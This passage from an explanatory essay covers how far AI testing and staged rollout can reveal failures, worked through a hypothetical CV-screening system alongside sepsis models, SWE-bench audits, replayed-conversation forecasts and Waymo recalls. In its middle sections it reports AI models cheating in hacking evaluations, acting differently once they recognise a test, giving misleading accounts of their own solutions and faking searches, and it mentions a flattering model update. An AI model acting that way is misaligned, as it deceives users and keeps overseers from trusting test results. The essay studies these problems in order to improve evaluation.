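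Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, would make it harder to drop a failed test or to test on convenient data. They would help less in deciding how high to set the pass mark, because they would be applying the same word, "appropriate". The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to employment systems without new legislation if it finds internal control ineffective and enough notified bodies have the capacity.

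Outside review can also expose a threshold that is too vague to apply. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold, which suggests that it needed more precise wording.

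It would be better if standards fixed the test method and providers publicly set the thresholds. A standard for recruitment tools could specify which groups to compare, which changes to make to a CV and how many times to repeat a run. Employers could then compare two products, which is impossible while each provider declares accuracy using a metric it chose itself. Article 15(2) supports this approach, but it only requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods.

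Article 9(8) requires AI providers to fix their metrics and thresholds before testing, but it doesn't require them to lodge these with anyone. Without a dated record outside the company's control, an inspector in 2028 will find it hard to tell whether a threshold was set before or after the test. The leading medical journals have dealt with the same problem since 2005 by refusing to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them, with their main outcome measure, before enrolling the first patient.

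## What a passed test shows about later use

When the CV-screening system passes its tests, the company knows how it handled one collection of applications in one technical set-up. Its customers want to know how the system will handle 100,000 new applications a day, possibly for years. To infer that from the test, the company has to make five assumptions:

1. The test cases resemble real use.
2. There are enough of them.
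3. The grading notices failures.
4. The system behaves in tests as it does in use.
5. Neither the system nor the world changes afterwards.

Extra effort on one of these doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the system always misreads two-column CVs, which make up 2% of the total, and the company's tests leave them out, the system can pass without an error and then misread 2,000 applications on its first full day. A test ten times as large would still miss the problem if it left out two-column CVs.

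### Whether the test cases resemble real use

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record what happens to each patient and outsiders can compare those records with a model's predictions. The best-known case is a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it.

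*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

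The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap between the two figures, because Epic had defined sepsis partly through billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, which suggests that the company no longer considered results from other hospitals enough.

Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng (2022) looked for the same effect across radiology in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images that researchers had tested both on data from the original source and on data from elsewhere. Performance was lower on the outside data for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. An algorithm that passes its original test therefore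 often performs only modestly worse elsewhere, but a developer can't tell from the original score whether its product will drop by 0.10 or more. The review covered only algorithms that had been tested elsewhere, and the teams who do that may be more careful than most.

These results support the CV company's plan to test on employers it didn't use in development, but a test on ten Dutch and German employers is still a poor guide to how well the system will work for one in Lisbon.

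A model's performance at a new site can also depend on chance during training. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier fifty times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The fifty versions were almost equally accurate on the usual test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was more than two points on pixelated copies of those images. The researchers, most of them at Google, found a similar pattern in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Models with nearly the same test score differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

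They call the cause underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. One version of the CV system might learn to judge work experience, while another might learn phrases that experienced Dutch applicants happen to use. Both would match the recruiter panel's judgments on Dutch applications, but only the first would still work in Portugal.

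The company can look for this quite cheaply by training several versions and running them all on Portuguese applications, without paying anyone to score those applications first. If the versions disagree much more on these than on Dutch applications, the Dutch test score is a poor guide to performance in Portugal. If they agree, that is only mildly reassuring, since they could all share a fault. Underspecification also means the company can't assume that a retrained version will do as well with customers as the old one did just because their test scores match.

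### Whether there are enough test cases

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is very small for some value of p, a clean run is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

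n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If the CV system handles 30,000 test applications without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000. At 100,000 applications a day, that result is consistent with anything from zero to ten failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company needs 300,000 clean trials. The first section calculated that a 95% chance of a day without errors requires an error rate of about one in two million. Supporting that rate takes about six million clean trials, the equivalent of two months of full use.

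One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 30,000 trials, the company can rule out only failure rates above roughly 16 a day. It could fix the fault and restart the count, but the repaired system would then need its own 30,000 trials.

Grading the trials takes far more work than running them. To meet the stricter limit of 0.1% for missed strong applicants, the company needs 3,000 strong applicants in each language without one miss. Only a fifth of applications are strong, so the panel has to score 15,000 per language, or 90,000 for all six. If three recruiters spend five minutes each on every application, that takes 22,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The 1% limit would take a tenth of that time, which is probably why a company would choose it.

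The rule also assumes independent trials, and 30,000 applications from ten employers may amount to far fewer. If the system fails on every application from an employer whose online form it can't read, and on no others, a test with no failures shows only that it can read ten employers' forms. Solving the same equation with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26%, so the system could still be unable to read the forms of about a quarter of future employers.

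In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two researchers at NASA, worked out what these limits mean for aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one machine would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and even a thousand machines would need 340 years. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, which would be just as hard to show.

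Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Their *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) showed that if a system has run for a certain time without failure, someone with no other evidence should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 clean test applications, the CV company should expect about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean, and about a 23% chance that a full day's 100,000 will be. The company could reasonably be more confident if it had good evidence about the system's design, which the test doesn't provide.

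Self-driving cars are a less extreme case, but they would still need years of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

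All these calculations treat each trial as a success or failure, but a trial can contain more information than that. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once. A test that runs the request once will almost certainly record a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests, and extended that trend to far more requests than they had tested. The method uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

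The method worked for a range of behaviours, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, on up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had used to make the forecast. Most forecasts of the worst single request came within a factor of ten of the measured value. These forecasts are imprecise, but a test with no failures gives only an upper limit.

Extrapolation assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones and that the trend continues beyond the data. A developer can't fully check either assumption before release. The CV company could record how close each strong applicant came to the bottom half of the ranking and use the near misses to estimate how often one will end up there. This would help it learn more from a limited number of good test cases, but the estimate wouldn't account for a layout that never appeared in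 the sample.

### Whether the grading notices failures

The rule of three counts only the failures that the grader detects. If the grader detects a share s of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With a grader that detects half, 30,000 trials with no detected failures are consistent with up to 20 failures a day. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind, however many trials the company runs.

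The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to get grading right. It contains 500 problems, each a real software bug or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests that it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this set in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers assigned to each, and removed the faulty ones. Developers then reported scores on it with most major model releases.

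OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests covered two or three separate bugs although the description mentioned only one.

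The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, not to the whole benchmark. That is still 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and faulty grading could account for many of those.

Faulty tests of this kind make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also found that training data can inflate scores, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the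 software's release notes.

OpenAI's audit shows that a pass had come to depend partly on whether the model had seen the answer, not that broken code was passing the tests. A company that buys the model to work on its own private code gets no benefit from that memory, so a model can score well and still be unable to fix unfamiliar bugs. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". Three experts had checked each of those 82 problems, which is also a warning for the CV company because it plans to rely on three recruiters.

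A grader that checks only the final result can also miss how the system got there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 475 times, cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The cheating included searching the web for the answer and getting around the limits of the test environment. A grader that checks only for the hidden text would count a successful shortcut as skill. The figures are probably too low, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some of the cheating. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

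Asking the system doesn't solve this. When AISI later asked the models about their shortcuts, the models called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes how easily a model's explanations can mislead a person. An automated grader had marked some solutions by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader had a bug. The code showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the solution differed slightly from the ones the model claimed to have used.

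A testing standard can hide failures, as another example from medicine shows. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) re-examined the Epic tool, changing only which of its predictions counted. The tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay counted. This fell to 62% with only the predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, with only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. The tool had apparently picked up signs that doctors were already suspicious, which raised its score over the whole stay.

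The CV company would make the same mistake if it graded the system against past hiring decisions while letting it see the recruiters' notes. The system would agree with the recruiters very often, but the test wouldn't show whether it could judge an application on its own.

### Whether the system behaves in tests as it does in use

When a system behaves differently in use than it did in testing, the cause is often ordinary. The CV company might test with clean text, while the live product has to extract the text from a PDF. Or the live product might cut long CVs short at busy times, which never happens on a quiet test server. But a system can also respond to the test itself. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

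A language model can often work out from the text it receives that it is being tested, without being programmed to do so. In tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards.

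The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which needn't change what it does. Anthropic's own audits looked more directly at the effect on its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair because, without the direction of the change, a reader can't tell whether the tests make the model look better or worse than it is.

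Two experiments from November 2026 measured whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test, and the results seem at first to conflict. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On this evidence, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look more honest than it is. The evidence is thin, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and took the main figures from a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

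In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations with real users, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

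The two results conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A model that knows this can behave well, while one that wrongly thinks the test measures persistence may ignore a warning in order to finish the task. If this is right, how often a model suspects a test is a poor guide to how misleading the test is, and developers would also need to record what the model thinks the test measures.

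One way around the problem is to build the test from real use, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools the model had used. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, which OpenAI can check later by running the same grader on real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

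Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional tests do. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It also reasoned openly about being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in one set of traditional alignment tests, but in less than 0.02% of real and replayed conversations.

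The replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. Across 60 comparisons of forecast and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecaster who knew only that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others would probably also get a high correlation.

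A comparison with a simpler forecast supports this doubt. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the replay with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay did better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and on average it was no more accurate. But where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better in 8 of 11 cases. So replaying helps mainly when a rate has changed substantially, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but their method included an improvement made after the model's release, so nobody had these exact forecasts when OpenAI decided to release it.

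The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The large errors remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so the cause was mostly technical differences between the replay and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a test built from real conversations can therefore give inaccurate forecasts because of its set-up, though developers can fix that.

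Replay is also difficult with agents, which may search files or send messages hundreds of times during one task. The new model may take a step that the old one never took, so there is no recorded response to replay, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original records and code. When a model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, it picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

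A replay can miss rare failures, as the researchers acknowledge. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The conversations also came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business customers and anything with an attached file. Excluding attached files would make the method useless for a CV system, which receives nothing else.

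Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to give an outside evaluator a rough idea of which problems are common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes replay as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

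The CV company could test updates in the same way, by running last month's applications through the new version before any customer gets it and looking closely at every applicant whose place on a shortlist changes. It has no past applications to replay for its first customer, but it could ask that employer for old ones if data protection law allows it.

### Whether the system and the world stay the same

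A test gives evidence about one version of a system, but companies often change their products. If the CV company rents a language model from a laboratory, the laboratory may replace the model. A new PDF reader or a reworded instruction to the model can also change the scores, though the people who sell the product may not consider either a new version.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence the company can collect about any one version. If it updates its system every week, each version handles 700,000 applications. If none of them fails, and the company would have noticed a failure, then by the rule of three it can rule out only rates above about three failures a week. By then, it has already replaced that version. To claim a lower rate, the company has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for the earlier results to still apply. That argument is plausible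 after a small repair to the PDF reader, but much harder to make after retraining, because of underspecification.

Conditions can change after a test even if the software stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that the Epic tool's daily alerts rose by 43% when COVID-19 reached the United States, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had an infection that was not in the model's training data. Staff might not have been able to predict the number of alerts even from an excellent test done the year before.

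Smaller changes also happen between releases. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The largest changes came with new models, but a developer that tests only at release would miss much of the variation in between.

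Some changes happen because of the system itself. Once applicants learn that a CV-screening tool scores certain phrases highly, they will use them, and career advisers will teach them to. This makes the tool worse, as chatbot-written CVs do, but here it happens because many employers use the tool. The company can't test for this with past applications, because those applicants didn't know about the tool. It could give some applicants advice on how to score well, ask them to rewrite their CVs, and see how much the ranking changes. That would measure how vulnerable the tool is, but the company can learn how quickly applicants will adapt only through post-market monitoring.

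## Staged rollout and what it can detect

Some failures appear only when real people use a system, however carefully its developer tested it. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a few people first and tries to notice such failures before they affect many more, so what the rollout detects depends heavily on who the first users are.

### Who gets the new version first

Developers use five main forms of staging, often several in a row.

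In shadow running, the new version processes real inputs but nobody uses its outputs. The CV company could run a new version beside the old one on all 100,000 daily applications while recruiters see only the old rankings, so the test wouldn't affect any applicant. The company would learn whether the new version can handle the volume, which files it can't read and where the two versions disagree, but not what recruiters would have done with the new rankings. Shadow running also works poorly for agents, because an agent that can't send its email never gets the reply it would have to deal with next.

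Many companies let their own staff use a new version first. Employees know what the product should do, so they notice and report more failures than customers would. But they are few and tend to resemble each other. If the CV company's recruiters use the system to hire programmers, they learn little about how it ranks nurses.

The company can also start with vetted users, such as an employer whose recruiters agree to read every application for the first month. That makes failures much easier to notice, although users who agree to this are probably more careful than later customers. (Whether such a pilot already counts as a release in law is a separate question.)

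In a regional release, everyone in one place gets the new version. This can reveal effects that appear only when many users are close together, such as applicants in Ireland sharing tips on how to score well. But regions also differ in other ways, which makes them hard to compare. If complaints are higher in Ireland than in the Netherlands, the cause could be the new version or the Irish job market.

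Releasing a new version to a small random share of users gives the best comparison, because apart from the version the two groups differ only by chance. But the people who get the new version didn't choose to take part and usually don't know about it. If the CV company split the applicants for one vacancy between two versions, people competing for the same job would get scores that may not be comparable. It should therefore randomly assign each vacancy to one version, and the 1,000 applications a day that make up 1% of its traffic might then come from only ten vacancies.

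### How a company runs a staged rollout

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system they developed at Uber. A switch in the software, called a feature flag, controls which users get a new feature. In their example, the feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days.

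At each stage before the last, a control group the same size as the group receiving the new version keeps the old one. The remaining users also keep the old version, but the company leaves them out of the analysis. If it included them, an ordinary change in conditions could look like a fault in the new version. Suppose recruiters overrule 5% of the CV system's rankings in a quiet week and 10% in a busy one, whichever version they use. The new version handles 1% of vacancies in the quiet week and 50% in the busy one. If the company pools both weeks and compares the new version with everything else, recruiters appear to overrule the new version 9.9% of the time and the old one 6.7%, though the versions are equally good. With groups of equal size in each week, both rates are 9.9%.

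The company then needs guard metrics, measurements that can stop the rollout. Uber's examples include the share of sessions in which the app crashes and the share in which the user places an order. For the CV system, they could be the share of unreadable files, the time to score an application, the share of rankings that recruiters overrule and the ratio of shortlisting rates between applicant groups. A problem has to show up in a guard metric within the waiting time, which is the minimum length of each stage. If recruiters take ten days to open a shortlist, a one-day stage can reveal unreadable files but not bad rankings.

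Zhao and colleagues compare three rules for widening the rollout:

- A time-based rule moves to the next stage after a fixed time without an alarm.
- A power-based rule picks the number of users needed to detect a change of a chosen size.
- A risk-based rule widens as fast as it can while keeping the estimated chance of exceeding a set amount of harm below a limit, such as 10%.

To test these rules, Zhao and colleagues took data from a harmless feature, split the users at random 200 times, and altered one metric in the treatment group by about 5%. All three rules led to an alarm in at least 97% of runs, after 44 to 58 hours on average. A schedule that released the feature to 10% of users on the second day exceeded the harm limit in 22% of runs, compared with 12% for a schedule that released it to 5%. The risk-based rule also exceeded the limit in 12% of runs, but released harmless features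 to everyone after 52 hours instead of 67. A company new to staged rollout could reasonably begin with a slow fixed schedule, and the researchers also recommend starting with the time-based rule.

When a guard metric triggers an alarm, the developer or the system switches everyone back to the old version. This switch has to work without relying on the new version, and it doesn't undo decisions already made. The CV company should record which version scored each application, so it can rescore affected applicants and tell employers before they send rejections.

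### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

A rollout system may check its metrics every hour, but with an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If two versions are equally good, a test at the 5% level produces a false alarm 5% of the time when the company looks at the data once. If it looks 20 times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 25%. Developers who get that many false alarms will start to ignore them.

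A sequential test lets a company check the results repeatedly during a rollout. The kind used at Uber calculates a ratio: how well the data fit a real difference between the versions, divided by how well they fit no difference. The ratio starts at 1. If the versions are equally good, it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long the game lasts. A company that raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout, no matter how often it checks.

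A test that allows repeated looks at the data is less sensitive at any given moment than a test with a single look. A single-look test requires a difference of about two standard errors (the standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance), while the formula that Zhao and colleagues use requires at least three. For the same measured difference, reaching that threshold takes roughly 2.4 times as much data. However, the company can stop as soon as a large problem shows up.

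The test also assumes that observations are independent, but they often aren't, because one Uber user can have several sessions. When the researchers ignored this, the false alarm rate went above 5%. They corrected it by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the average changed when they left each group out. The CV company's applications for the same vacancy aren't independent either, so with only ten vacancies a day, 1,000 applications provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would.

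Later work deals with other kinds of metric. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives sequential tests for counts of events, such as errors and successful sign-ins. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method that has caught bugs at Netflix and can stop a release automatically. The method compares the whole distribution of a metric, so it can detect that a version is much slower for a few users even if the average hardly changes. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows how to reach a result sooner by adjusting for other factors that affect the metric.

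Rare failures are hard to compare with any of these methods. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the CV company would need about 380,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate from one to two in 10,000. Collecting that many at 1% of traffic would take more than a year, even if the company recorded every failure. It therefore has to rely on somebody noticing an individual case when failures are rare.

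### The chance of noticing a failure

Let p be the probability that a use of the system fails, and d the probability that somebody notices a failure and reports it. Each use then leads to a noticed failure with probability pd, and to none with probability 1 − pd. If uses are independent, the chance that n uses pass without a noticed failure is (1 − pd)^n. The chance of noticing at least one is therefore:

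1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(pd), which is the rule of three with pd in place of p.

For the CV system, d = 0.1 may well be too high, since recruiters rarely read the applications at the bottom of the list. At 1% of traffic, n grows by 1,000 a day. If the system fails in 1% of uses, pd is 0.001, and the company needs about 3,000 uses, or three days. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, pd is 0.00001, and the company needs 300,000 uses, or 300 days.

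By the time the company has a 95% chance of noticing the problem, the expected number of failures is n × p, or 3/d, which is 30 when d = 0.1. This number doesn't depend on the failure rate or the size of the first stage. A smaller stage spreads the same 30 failures over a longer time, so it reduces only the failures that happen between noticing the problem and withdrawing the version. The table assumes that withdrawal takes one day.

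| Failure rate | Time to 95% at 1% of traffic | Failures before withdrawal | Time to 95% at full traffic | Failures before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 days | 40 | 43 minutes | 1,030 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 31 | 7 hours | 130 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 days | 30 | 3 days | 40 |

For a common failure, the small first stage spares about 1,000 applicants and makes the company wait three days. For the rarest failure in the table, it spares about ten, and the company would have to wait most of a year. No company would wait that long, and it isn't clear that it should, especially if the new version also fixes faults in the old one.

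With Uber's five-day schedule, the CV company would be almost certain to notice the common failure by the end of the second day. For the failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, it would have only a 53% chance of noticing before the new version reached everybody.

A higher d helps much more with rare failures. At d = 0.5, the company would notice the one-in-10,000 failure within 60 days, after about six failures instead of 30. But if the company can only notice a bad ranking by reading the application, somebody has to read half of all applications. At five minutes each, those 500 applications a day would take about 42 hours of work. Automatic checks take less work where they exist. For example, a second program could extract the dates from each CV and flag any disagreement.

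The formula is optimistic because it gives the chance that somebody notices a single failure, and a single complaint about a ranking looks much like any other. If the company investigates only after three reports, the waiting times roughly double, to six days for the common failure and 630 days for the rare one.

### Failures that a small first stage misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any company will wait. If a new version slightly favours confident writing when screening job applications, an employer might take a year to notice that its new staff are all rather alike, or might never notice. During the rollout, d for this harm is close to zero. Early metrics can even make a harmful change look good, as when the few users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 seemed to like it. One partial remedy is to leave a small random group on the old version for some months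 after everyone else has moved, so that the company can compare the two groups for differences that emerge slowly.

The first stage of a rollout cannot reveal failures that affect only groups missing from it. Zhao and colleagues warn about this for features that a company tries out in a couple of cities and then releases in all of them. If the CV company starts with one Dutch employer, it cannot notice a failure on Portuguese applications, however long it waits. A random share of traffic includes Portuguese applications, but small groups still appear rarely. A CV format that one applicant in 10,000 uses will turn up about once every ten days at 1% of traffic.

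Attackers may also wait until the system is widely used. An applicant, or more likely a company that sells CV advice, might discover a line of hidden text that gets past the system's defences. Using it while the new version handles ten vacancies a day would gain them little and could alert the provider. The trick becomes worth selling once hundreds of employers use the system. A first stage without attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks won't work, and red-teaming provides better evidence.

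### Waymo's school buses and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stages both its software releases and its expansion to new cities and kinds of road, but several failures have still got through.

One began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars also had an older feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case happened on 22 September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator. The earlier weeks of narrower use had apparently not revealed the mistake, which is unsurprising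 if it was rare and few cars had the software.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case without a police citation, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company rolled out a fix in steps from 5 to 17 November. The last of 12 citations dates from 14 November, before the rollout was complete. Staging a fix limits the damage if the fix is bad, but it also leaves some people exposed to a fault the company already knows about. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix had failed, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

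Waymo drove employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year before offering freeway trips to some paying riders, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo said in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) that it would extend the service to more riders over time.

Five months later, cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases of cars passing ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made improvements. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles and versions of the driving system going back to March 2022, so the fault was probably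 present throughout the staff stage.

According to the recall report, Waymo updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

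California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a fix. Before the cars can return to freeways, the state wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

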